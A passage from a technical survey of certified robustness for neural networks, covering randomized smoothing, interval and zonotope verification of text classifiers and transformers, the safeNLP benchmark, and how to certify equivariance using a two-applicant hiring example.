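*LipNeXt* (2026), which favors networks with deterministic certificates, argues that even an error rate of 0.1 percent is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The first point is fair, since 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. The second seems overstated, because when the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of samples gives the same radius with an error probability of one in a million.

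A more serious danger is putting the wrong probability into the formula. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the classifier has low confidence and count only the rest. If a system discards nine copies in ten and A wins 0.9 of the remaining votes, A's share of all copies is only 0.09, and the proof applies to the share of all copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example in which using the share of remaining votes yields a radius of 0.19, although the decision flips at a distance of 0.10. The paper also reports such false certificates for a confidence filter released by other researchers. Including the discarded copies in the total makes the certificate valid again, usually with a smaller radius.

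### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to g, the vote, and gives no guarantee for f, the original network. f might even return B at x while returning A on 90 percent of the noisy copies. Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy g. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends smoothing to predictors with random outputs, rules out using its method where the result has to match the original model, as in simulations of physical systems.

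Making a prediction by vote takes fewer samples than certifying it. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made each prediction from 100 noisy copies in 0.15 seconds. The deployed program can only estimate g, so it abstains when the vote is close. It abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 copies and on 1 percent with 10,000. The certificate rules out a wrong switch from A to B, up to the stated error, but an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to a tie and make the program abstain.

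### Accuracy and model calls

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also hides more of the image and makes the vote less one-sided. For scale, a change of length 1 could raise one color value from zero to its maximum or alter 1,000 values by 8 of their 255 steps each. Sun and colleagues report the following certified accuracies on ImageNet.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
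|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each input | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1 is much higher than the best result of 2019, 37 percent. Most classifiers do badly on noisy images unless they have trained on them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that this weakens the claim that smoothing works for any classifier. The theorem holds for any classifier, but an off-the-shelf one tends to get poor certificates, and training on noise lowers accuracy on clean images. The systems in the table avoid much of this problem by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

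The third row shows the method of Sun and colleagues, in which a second network picks the noise level σ for each input. The proof requires σ to be constant throughout the certified ball, so they smooth this second network too and certify its choice. On CIFAR-10, the combination beat every fixed noise level at radii of 1.75 and 2. On ImageNet, it was not the best at any radius in the table, even though they had given its classifier extra training. Its advantage is that one system does reasonably well at both small and large radii.

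The number of model calls is a bigger obstacle to everyday use. With 100,000 samples, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019, so the usual validation set of 50,000 images would have taken more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per input for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 samples on a newer processor, and 23 seconds for their own method. *RRISE* (2026) argues that sampling for every input still makes smoothing hard to deploy where answers must come quickly.

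One way to reduce the number of calls is to accept a smaller radius. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that n samples give, on average, about 1 − 1.64z/√n times the radius that unlimited samples would give, where z is about 3.3 for an error probability of 0.001. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They attached an image to each harmful request, added noise only to the image, and had another language model judge whether each answer was harmful. With 100 samples, they got about half the radius that 10,000 gave, and certification took 2.8 seconds, compared with about 38 seconds for 1,000 samples.

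The certificate covers the judge's verdict, and extending it to the true content of the answers requires an extra assumption. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, and prove that the radius then remains valid if the error rate is below one half. Without equal error rates, the certificate can be wrong about the answers. For example, if two thirds of the answers were harmful, a judge that passed 40 percent of harmful answers and never rejected a harmless one would label 60 percent of all answers harmless, and the majority verdict being certified would be false.

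Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the number of model calls further by weakening the guarantee. They replace the full certificate with a quick test, such as whether the classifier's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of ordinary inputs so that, on average, the test approves a flipped decision for at most 5 percent of future inputs. In an ImageNet experiment with a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70 percent of images with 2,000 model calls each. The quick test approved 56 percent with 51 calls, 50 of them used to find the majority class. Running the full certificate whenever an image failed the quick test raised approval to 72 percent, with 829 calls. An average error rate of 5 percent may be acceptable for a photo service, but all the errors could fall on one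 class or one group of users.

### Many small changes at once

A ball is a poor fit for the perturbation sets of the last section, in which every pixel could change a little. If d numbers each change by ε, the total change has length ε√d. A radius R therefore covers a change to every number at once only if each changes by at most R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so changing each by one step out of 255 moves the image by √150,528/255, or about 1.52. In 2019 the best certified accuracy was 37 percent at radius 1 and 19 percent at radius 2, so even a one-step change throughout the image was hard to certify against.

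Other kinds of noise don't solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable change to each input value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that any noise that protects every possible classifier against a fixed change per pixel must grow with the number of pixels, until it obscures the image.

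These results are less damaging when the extra pixels are redundant. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter observed that larger images remain recognizable under more noise. If each side of an image is four times as long, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large. Because the square root of d also grows by a factor of four, the certified change per pixel stays about the same. The limit is more serious when the extra numbers carry information that averaging would destroy.

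*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound that also contains a factor of 1/√d for straight-line distance. For Gaussian noise, however, the other factor grows like σ√d, so the two roughly cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ in any dimension. Another partial remedy is to put more noise on the pixels that matter less, as *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) proposes.

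Numerical noise can't be added directly to text, because words aren't numbers. One solution is to add the noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, and another is to replace words at random with synonyms.

### Transformations that move the input far

The proof works only to the extent that the two noise clouds overlap. Two Gaussian clouds whose centers are a distance d apart share a fraction 2Φ(−d/2σ) of their probability mass. With σ at 0.25, this is 52 percent at a distance of 0.32 and less than one part in a million at 2.5, where the votes around x put almost no limit on the votes around x′.

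Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees preserves its content but usually changes its pixels by much more than a certificate based on pixel noise covers. Some methods add noise to the angle instead, so that a rotation by a few degrees counts as a small change, but there is no small version of swapping two names.

If a classifier is already invariant, its certificates can cover inputs much farther away. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann) proves that Gaussian smoothing preserves invariance to rotating a point cloud or reordering its points. The smoothed classifier therefore gives the same answer for every rotated or reordered version of a certified input, however far that version is from the original. Under suitable conditions, smoothing can also preserve equivariance. But the invariance must come from the classifier's design, because adding noise doesn't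 prove it.

Swapping Ana's and Ben's files moves the input from (7, 3) to (3, 7), a distance of about 5.7. With noise of one year, the two clouds of noisy inputs overlap by about half a percent, and a certificate reaching from one point to the other would take roughly 900 million samples that all give the same answer. More noise would reduce that number, but a larger radius would not help here. Schuchardt and colleagues note that a perturbation set large enough to contain every transformed input would also contain inputs that need different answers. The swapped file is one such input. A certificate that covered both points would show that Ana gets the job at each of them, and so that the vote is not equivariant.

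## Proving stability under listed word changes

A positive film review stays positive if the writer replaces "good" with "great". One can therefore define the perturbation set for text by listing in advance the substitutes for each word that should leave the answer unchanged. These substitutions produce a finite set of sentences, so in principle a program could run the network on all of them.

In practice there are too many sentences to check one by one. If each of 20 words has 8 substitutes, each position has nine options, so there are 9^20 sentences, or about 1.2 × 10^19. Checking them all at a billion per second would take almost 400 years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query a model has to try every input in the worst case, since any input it skipped might change the output. A faster proof needs some knowledge of how the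 model computes its answer.

The worst sentence is easy to find for some models, such as a classifier that gives each word a score and adds the scores up. That sentence has the worst substitute at every position, so a program can find it with 20 × 9 = 180 lookups. In a neural network, the effect of one substitute usually depends on the other words, so choosing position by position no longer gives the exact answer, though it can still give a bound.

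### A box around each word

A network that reads text first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words with similar uses. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) computed the smallest box containing the embeddings of each word and its substitutes. Interval bounds then pass through the network as they do for pixels. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the prediction stays the same for all 9^20 sentences. This check takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

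The box also contains points that match no word. Suppose the embeddings are (0.8, 0.3) for "good", (1.0, 0.6) for "great" and (0.5, 0.1) for "fine", and a unit subtracts the second number from the first. The three words give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, but the box allows anything from −0.1 to 0.9. The lowest value comes from the point (0.5, 0.6), which takes its first number from "fine" and its second from "great".

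If the program does the subtraction for each word before taking the interval, it gets 0.4 to 0.5. Jia and colleagues did this by adding a trainable layer that processes each word separately and taking the intervals over its outputs. Without that layer, they could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2 percent certified accuracy on their development set.

Their main test used film reviews from IMDB, which the network had to classify as positive or negative. Each word had up to eight substitutes, its nearest neighbors in a set of embeddings designed to keep antonyms apart. A language model removed substitutes that made the sentence much less likely. The median review still had 10^31 versions, and the largest number for any review was 10^271. These are the results for the convolutional network on 1,000 reviews:

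| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The attack searches for a harmful combination of substitutes and may miss some, so the true share of reviews that the network classifies correctly in every version lies between the two columns. For the network with certified training, the columns are within a percentage point of each other. Certified training lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89 to 81 percent. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

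Jia and colleagues also considered avoiding the need for a verifier by giving all substitutes for a word the same embedding. Swapping them would then leave the network's input, and therefore its output, unchanged. But substitutes have their own substitutes, so all words linked by a chain of substitutions must share one embedding. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Keeping a separate list for each word avoids this problem because each list contains only that word's direct substitutes.

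The lists can also contain names. Suppose a text mentions two applicants twice each, and all four mentions have the list "Ana, Ben". The perturbation set has 16 texts, but only the original and the fully swapped version use the names consistently. If the task is to judge whether the text is friendly, a certificate for all 16 proves that swapping the names doesn't change the model's output for this text, and the 14 inconsistent texts only make the proof harder. If the task is to name the better applicant, a model that handles the swap correctly fails the stability check, because it gives different answers for the original and swapped texts.

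### When only a few words change

A box for each word lets every word change at once, which is too pessimistic if the aim is to cover, say, up to three typos. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used a smaller shape in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

Let x be the list of all the embeddings in the sentence. One substitution moves it to x + d₁, and three substitutions at different places move it to x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃. That last point is the average of x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃. With fewer than three substitutions, x replaces the missing terms in the average. The program therefore triples every possible single change, adds each result to x, and encloses these points and x in the smallest convex shape, which contains every sentence with up to three changes. It runs each corner of this shape through the first layer, records the lowest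 and highest value of every unit, and uses ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

The number of corners grows only with the number of single changes, while the number of sentences grows much faster. With typos limited to neighboring keys, the short review "you've seen them a million times" already has 2,951 versions with up to three typos, and the largest set in the test data had 1,436,026. Those numbers are still small enough for exhaustive checking, so Huang and colleagues could compare both the attack and the certificate with the truth. They used short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank:

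| Training | Accuracy, no typos | Under attack | On every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On attacked sentences | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training on attacked sentences mostly taught the network to resist the attack used to create them, although it seemed to work very well. In one case, the attack failed to change the prediction, but mistyping "your" as "tour" would have changed it.

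The difference was much smaller for synonyms. No sentence had more than 5,136 versions, and the share of sentences classified correctly in all their versions was 74.6 percent after training on attacked sentences and 76.5 percent after certified training. So certified training helped mainly where the perturbation set was too large for an attack to search well.

The list of synonyms had faults, such as allowing "fails loudly in execution" to become "fails aloud in execution", which few people would write. A certificate proves stability only under the listed substitutions, so its usefulness depends on how sensible they are.

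### Random synonyms

The networks certified in 2019 had few layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds were too loose to use on BERT, a much deeper language model whose base version has about 110 million parameters.

*SAFER* (2020) avoids the problem with randomized smoothing, which replaces words at random with synonyms, classifies many such versions of the text, and takes a vote. As with pixel noise, the proof depends on how much the noisy versions of two inputs overlap. Suppose the noise draws each replacement from a list of ten words, and the lists for "good" and "great" have eight words in common. Changing "good" to "great" in the input then leaves 80 percent of the noise unchanged. After r changes of this kind, the overlap is at least 0.8^r, so the winning class can lose at most 1 − 0.8^r of the votes. A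 class with 95 percent of the votes keeps at least 59 percent after two changes, but after three the bound drops to 46 percent, which is less than a majority, so the certificate fails.

If two words have identical lists, exchanging them doesn't affect the vote. Longer and more similar lists therefore give better certificates, but they also bring back the problem of merged synonyms. The 2022 paper criticizes SAFER's noise for connecting many unrelated words. In its comparison, SAFER gained some robustness only when its accuracy on unchanged text fell from 96 to 82 percent.

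*SAFER* reports a certified accuracy of 87.35 percent on IMDB with BERT. The 2022 paper reports 76.45 percent on IMDB for its own method, which smooths a learned representation of the text, and reports a lead of about seven points over the runner-up. The two papers almost certainly tested different things. Certified accuracy depends heavily on the word lists and the test sentences, so a higher percentage in one paper may only reflect a smaller perturbation set.

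*CertMoE* (2026) applies smoothing to a newer architecture, the mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only some of its parameters.

### Insertions and deletions

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, so it covers extra and missing words, which lists of substitutes don't. Smoothing over edit distance can use noise that deletes each word independently with some probability p. The output is then the class that the classifier predicts most often from the words that remain.

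If two texts differ by r substitutions, the noise deletes all r changed words with probability p^r, and the remaining words then have the same distribution for both texts. The winning class can therefore lose at most 1 − p^r of the votes. The same limit holds for any combination of r substitutions, insertions and deletions.

If p is 0.9 and a class has 99 percent of the votes, this proves stability for up to six edits. But a 20-word sentence then keeps only two words on average, too few for most classifiers to label it reliably. Reducing the noise doesn't solve this, because p^r must be more than one half even when the vote is unanimous, so certifying even a single edit requires deleting more than half of the words. Long, repetitive documents can tolerate such deletion much better than short sentences can.

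Edit distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. Inserting "not" is one edit, so a sentiment classifier certified for one edit around "the film was good" must give the same label to "the film was not good". This is the same problem as with the altered digits. Edit distance makes more sense for program files, since an attacker can often insert bytes without changing what the program does.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

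Smoothing certifies a vote, whereas certifying a transformer directly requires a verifier to bound attention, the step that lets each position in the text draw on the others. Every position has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To compute the output at one position, the network multiplies that position's query with the key of each position, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each key's position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total of these powers. The output is the average of the values, using these weights.

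An ordinary layer multiplies numbers that depend on the input by fixed weights. Attention multiplies queries by keys, which both depend on the input, and interval bounds on such products are loose. Suppose q lies between −1 and 1 and k always equals q. Their product is q², which is never negative, but interval bounds are computed as if q and k varied independently, so they allow anything from −1 to 1.

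Softmax causes a similar loss. If two positions have scores between 0 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73, and the two weights add up to 1. If both values are 10, the output is exactly 10. Interval bounds allow both weights to be low or both to be high, so they give a range from 5.4 to 14.6.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues were the first to verify transformers. The main obstacles they identified were that transformers multiply variable quantities together and that each position depends on the others.

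DeepT, a verifier from 2021, made much better bounds possible by tracking how numbers vary together. It uses zonotopes, in which each number is a center plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The unknowns play the same role as the angle did for rotated pixels. Sums and fixed multiples stay in this form, but products usually don't. For example, (1 + e)(1 − e) is 1 − e², so DeepT replaces e² with 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₂ is a new unknown that covers the error. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the same approach in another verifier, CORA, which fits a linear function to each nonlinear step and encloses the error in an interval.

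On average, DeepT certified radii 28 times as large as those certified by the best earlier method. It also certified transformers on long sentences in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking each version of these sentences separately would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Later work has refined the same steps. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tightens the bounds on the products and tests them on sentiment classification. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) computes the differences between scores before applying softmax, so that shared unknowns cancel. DeepT had provided a sound treatment of softmax for whole sets of inputs five years earlier, although this paper claims that none existed.

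### A list can be easier than a box

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) argues that softmax contributes less to the difficulty of certifying attention than is often assumed. A layer usually has several copies of the attention step, called heads. For a single head, finding the worst output is NP-hard when both the query and the keys vary within boxes, even with two tokens. When the query is fixed, the worst case over boxes can be computed in polynomial time, even though softmax is still applied. The difficulty therefore comes from multiplying a variable query by variable keys.

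Ataei also proves that the exact worst case is efficiently computable when each token has a finite list of substitutes. The reason is simple enough to give here. Fix the query word, and let position j have score s_j and value v_j, measured in whatever direction matters for the decision. The output is at least t exactly when

Σ e^(s_j) · (v_j − t) ≥ 0

Each term depends on the word at only one position, so for a given t, a program can choose the substitute that makes each term largest separately. It searches for the highest t at which the sum is still not negative. With 20 words and nine options each, the program repeats this for each of the nine possible query words, which takes about 1,500 evaluations per value of t instead of 9^20.

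The box made the problem manageable in 2019, but it turns the otherwise easy problem of finding an exact answer for a single attention head into an NP-hard one. A program can choose the substitute for each word separately only in the first layer, because after that the numbers at each position depend on all the words in the sentence.

Ataei developed an approximate certificate for regions around the tokens, whose error shrinks with the square of the regions' radius. He tested it on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The certificate's bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. He attributes much of CROWN's looseness to bounding one operation at a time, since the products and softmax may reach their worst cases at different inputs. But a bound on one head is still far from a certificate for the whole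 model's output.

### How large a language model

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify the whole of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. It tries to prove that the most likely next token, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, stays the same when the input moves by up to a given radius. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40 percent of 50 text samples.

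The method estimates an error term from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor of 2, so these certificates are not strict proofs. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54 percent, but an attack then changed the predicted token in two cases that had certificates at smaller radii. With a factor of 2 the attack found no such cases, but this doesn't prove that none exist. Unlike smoothing certificates, these certificates also have no stated error probability.

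A radius of 0.002 is also much too small to turn one word into another, so these results don't cover replacing even one word with a synonym. And the property concerns only one output token. To show that a 100-token answer stays fixed when the model always picks the most likely token, a verifier would have to prove that the top choice stays the same at all 100 steps.

GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. Certifying models of that size or larger currently requires either a method that treats the model as a black box, such as smoothing, or verifying a much smaller network attached to the model.

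### The safeNLP benchmark

SafeNLP, the text benchmark in the 2026 competition, uses a small attached network. The benchmark grew out of *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024). One of its tasks is to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which people can ask in many ways. Casadio and colleagues mention proposed laws that would require chatbots to answer this question truthfully. The other task concerns medical questions, where a wrong answer could do harm.

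A program builds each verification question from a sentence in the dataset. It generates rewordings of the sentence by changing characters or words or by rewriting the whole sentence. A language model turns each version into an embedding, here a single list of 30 numbers for the whole sentence. The program encloses these embeddings in a hyper-rectangle, a box with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 30 numbers. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box.

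With only 30 inputs, verification is easy by current standards, as α,β-CROWN's perfect score on the benchmark showed. But the verified network does not include the language model that processes the words. The certificate therefore applies only to lists of 30 numbers, and its usefulness depends on which sentences those numbers represent.

Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. It hardly matters for the boxes around single words, because those boxes are guaranteed to contain every sentence on the list. Any extra points in them make the proof harder but can't make it wrong. A safeNLP box also contains every rewording used to build it, but a program could check those directly by running the classifier on each one. The box is useful only for rewordings that nobody generated, and nothing guarantees that their embeddings fall inside it.

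A rough calculation shows how many rewordings the box might miss. Suppose the program generates n rewordings at random, and the 30 numbers vary independently. For any one number, a new rewording from the same source falls between the lowest and highest earlier values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). It must do so for all 30 to fall inside the box, which has probability ((n − 1)/(n + 1))^30. This is about 0.2 percent with 10 rewordings, 55 percent with 100, and 94 percent with 1,000. The numbers in real embeddings don't vary independently, so the true percentages will differ. They could be much lower for rewordings by actual users, who may not write like the program.

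At the same time, most of the box is empty. The smallest convex shape around 30 or fewer points has no volume in 30 dimensions, so practically all of the box lies outside it. Casadio and colleagues would prefer to use this shape, but computing it precisely is infeasible in so many dimensions, so they rotate the box to fit the points more closely. The empty space also affects counterexamples. If the verifier finds a point in the box with the wrong label, there may be no sentence with that embedding, and so no way for a user to trigger the error.

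Casadio and colleagues found that small balls around single sentences were easy to verify but contained few or no other sentences, while larger balls contained more but were harder to verify. Boxes around rewordings did better on both measures, partly because their size was suitable and partly because their shape was better. Training the classifier on such regions made more of them verifiable without reducing the share of new rewordings they contained.

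A box can also contain embeddings of sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its answers, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", no longer asks whether the listener is human. If the embedding of this sentence lies in a verified box, the certificate guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong. Shrinking the box makes such mistakes less likely but leaves out more true paraphrases.

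People can look for these errors by sampling sentences, embedding them and reading the ones that land in the box. They can't start from points in the box, because there is no general way to turn 30 numbers back into a sentence. A chatbot could embed each question as it arrives and check whether it falls in a verified box, but by then it could just run the classifier. For questions nobody has asked yet, the guarantee depends on where the language model will embed them, and the verification doesn't cover the language model.

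## What equivariance asks for

A stability certificate compares every output with the network's output at the original input. Under equivariance, f(gx) = g f(x), the correct output instead depends on the transformation g applied to the input.

Stability also has to concern one input at a time. A classifier that was stable at every input with the same radius, however small, would give the same answer everywhere, because a chain of small steps can connect any two inputs. Useful stability certificates therefore leave some inputs out. Equivariance, by contrast, can hold at every input without making the function trivial.

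### Neither property implies the other

A chooser that always picks Ana gives the same answer however the files change, so a stability certificate of any radius holds. But it is not equivariant, because swapping the names should change its answer to Ben, and it still picks Ana.

Conversely, a chooser can be equivariant and still reverse its decision after a tiny change in its input. Let d be Ana's years of experience minus Ben's, and suppose the chooser picks Ana when sin(1000d) is positive and Ben when it is negative. Swapping the files turns d into −d, which reverses the sign of the sine, so the answer always switches with the names. But the sign also reverses when d changes by π/1000 of a year, so about 28 more hours of experience for either applicant reverses the decision.

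If two applicants are exactly tied, with five years each, swapping their files leaves the input unchanged, so the answer must stay the same. Equivariance also requires the answer to switch. Neither "Ana" nor "Ben" meets both requirements, so an exactly equivariant chooser needs a third answer for ties, such as "no preference".

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that equivariance helps stability. They added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to image classifiers and report higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without training on attacked images. Part of their explanation is that the margin of an equivariant network is equally steep at every point of an orbit, provided the transformations preserve distances. A stability bound at one point then holds at every other point of that orbit.

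But a function can be equally steep everywhere on an orbit and still be very steep, as the sine chooser is, so this argument doesn't show that equivariance makes a network more stable. Wang and colleagues note that the network remains vulnerable to changes that point away from the orbit. Their robustness measure, CLEVER, relies on an estimate of steepness, so it doesn't provide certificates.

### A small head start

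The constant 7 in the network that chose between Ana and Ben was easy to spot. A smaller constant does less visible damage. Suppose a chooser scores two candidates and picks candidate 1 whenever

x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 > 0

and candidate 2 otherwise. At (1, 0.5) the left-hand side is 0.6. If each score can change by up to 0.2, then x₁ − x₂ is still at least 0.1, the left-hand side is at least 0.2, and candidate 1 stays ahead. This proves stability.

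Suppose candidate 1 scores 0.50 and candidate 2 scores 0.52. The left-hand side is 0.08, so candidate 1 wins despite its lower score. After a swap, the left-hand side is 0.12, and candidate 1 wins again. Candidate 1 wins both times whenever the scores differ by less than 0.1. If scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects 19 percent of all pairs.

The certificate at (1, 0.5) does not reveal the problem. The scores differ by at least 0.1 at every point it covers, so the chooser handles the swap correctly there.

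The head start makes the decision at (1, 0.5) more stable. Candidate 1 keeps the job as long as each score changes by less than 0.3. Without the head start, the limit would be 0.25, because a change of that size can bring both scores to 0.75. No equivariant chooser can exceed that limit, because any larger perturbation set contains some pair of scores and its swapped version, which need different answers. A stability certificate whose radius is more than half the difference between the scores therefore proves that the chooser is not equivariant.

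### Five reasons to expect more difficulty

If stability certificates don't settle equivariance, something else has to. There are five main reasons to expect that to be harder:

1. The correct output moves with the input, so a proof cannot aim at one fixed answer.
2. A proof has to compare two runs of the network, one on x and one on gx, and x itself may vary.
3. A transformed input can be very far from the original, while most stability methods cover only nearby inputs.
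4. The transformations may be unlimited. Any name could replace "Ana", including names that nobody has yet.
5. People also want guarantees for paraphrases, and there is no exact definition of when one sentence paraphrases another.

### Moving the output back

The movement of the correct output is the easiest of these to deal with. The verifier chooses the transformation g, so it knows g, and every element of a group has an inverse. Applying g⁻¹ to both sides of the equivariance condition gives

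g⁻¹ f(gx) = f(x)

Equivariance requires two outputs to be equal, just as stability does. For the two applicants, the verifier swaps the files, runs the chooser, swaps the name in the answer back, and compares the result with the original answer. If the chooser picks Ana before the swap and Ben after it, swapping "Ben" back gives "Ana" and the answers match. A chooser that always picks Ana fails, because swapping its second answer back gives "Ben".

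Applying the transformation to the original output works equally well. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) does this for networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. If P reorders the nodes, the verifier computes H(X) = F(PX) − PF(X) and tries to prove that H is zero, or at least close to it.

Either way, a program must be able to apply the transformation to outputs. This takes almost no computation if the output is a name, a class or a list of forces, since rotating forces means multiplying them by a fixed table of numbers. Free text can be harder. Suppose a model recommends Ana and adds that "she has seven years of experience". After the swap, it recommends Ben and writes "he". A program that only exchanges the two names would turn this back into a recommendation of Ana that still contains "he", so it would report a difference.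 The rule for the swap has to include pronouns, or the comparison has to ignore them.

The transformation also has to be reversible, so a renaming must be one-to-one. If someone replaces "Ana" with "Ben" in files that already mention Ben, no later replacement can separate the mentions of the two people.

With these conditions met, the moving output adds one cheap step to the comparison. It doesn't make equivariance fundamentally harder to certify.

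### Small changes and large transformations together

Real inputs can differ in both ways at once, as when someone swaps the names on two files and also corrects a date. Schuchardt and colleagues define a form of robustness that covers both changes, starting with a new way to measure the distance between inputs.

Compare the files (7, 3) and (3.5, 7.2). The largest change to either number is 4.2, which looks large. But if we swap the second pair, it becomes (7.2, 3.5), and the largest change is only 0.5. The action-induced distance is the distance after the best such alignment:

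d̂(x, x′) = the minimum of d(x, gx′) over all g in the group

This formula follows from three requirements. Transforming x′ should not change its distance from x. The new distance should never exceed the old one, so that close inputs stay close. And it should be the largest function that meets these two conditions, since otherwise a distance of zero between all inputs would qualify. The first two requirements give d̂(x, x′) = d̂(x, gx′) ≤ d(x, gx′) for every g, so d̂ can be no larger than the smallest of the values d(x, gx′). The third makes it equal to that value.

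For point clouds, the minimum can range over all rotations, shifts and reorderings of the points. For graphs, it ranges over all ways of matching up the nodes, and d̂ is then the number of edge additions and removals needed to make the two graphs the same. The right group depends on the task. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that ignoring rotation is sensible for images of cell nuclei but would make a 6 indistinguishable from a 9.

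Aligning the outputs in the same way would be a mistake. The answers "Ana" and "Ana" match without any transformation, and "Ana" and "Ben" match after a swap, so a comparison that always used the best alignment would accept every chooser. The verifier must instead undo the particular transformation that it applied to the input. This gives the full definition. A prediction f(x) is equivariant-robust, with input radius ε and output tolerance δ, if

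d_out( f(x), g⁻¹ f(gx′) ) ≤ δ

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and every g in the group. Here d_out measures the distance between outputs. To look for a violation, one changes x slightly, transforms the result, runs the model, undoes the transformation on the output, and checks how far this is from the original prediction.

If the group contains only the "do nothing" transformation, the definition is ordinary robustness. If ε is zero, it limits how far the model departs from equivariance at x. Because the group comes from the task, the definition also applies to models that are not equivariant, and can reveal that they are not.

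For example, the biased chooser is stable at (1, 0.5) for changes below 0.3, but it is equivariant-robust there only for changes up to 0.2. Larger changes can produce pairs such as (0.75, 0.70), where candidate 1 wins both before and after the swap. At (0.52, 0.50), the chooser isn't equivariant even when ε is zero. An equivariance certificate concerns one starting input, so a valid one at (1, 0.5) doesn't prove that the chooser is equivariant elsewhere.

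### When ordinary robustness is enough

Certifying this definition seems to require a lot of computation, since the condition must hold for every x′ and every g. Even computing d̂ can be infeasible. For graphs, deciding whether the distance is below a given number is NP-hard.

However, suppose the model is equivariant under the same group as the task. Then f(gx′) = g f(x′), and so

g⁻¹ f(gx′) = g⁻¹ g f(x′) = f(x′)

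The transformation cancels, leaving the requirement that f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most δ whenever x′ is within ε of x, which is ordinary robustness. An equivariant model is therefore equivariant-robust at x if and only if it is robust there in the ordinary sense, with the same ε and δ. This holds however far gx is from x and however many transformations the group contains, and the verifier never has to compute d̂.

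In the network for Ana and Ben without the constant 7, Ana wins at (7, 3) even if each number changes by up to a year, because she still leads by at least two years. Equivariance then implies that Ben wins at every input within a year of (3, 7), so nobody needs to run a verifier there.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the group. A cloud of 1,024 points has more than 10^2,639 possible orderings, and for a model that handles reordering correctly, one ordinary certificate covers all of them.

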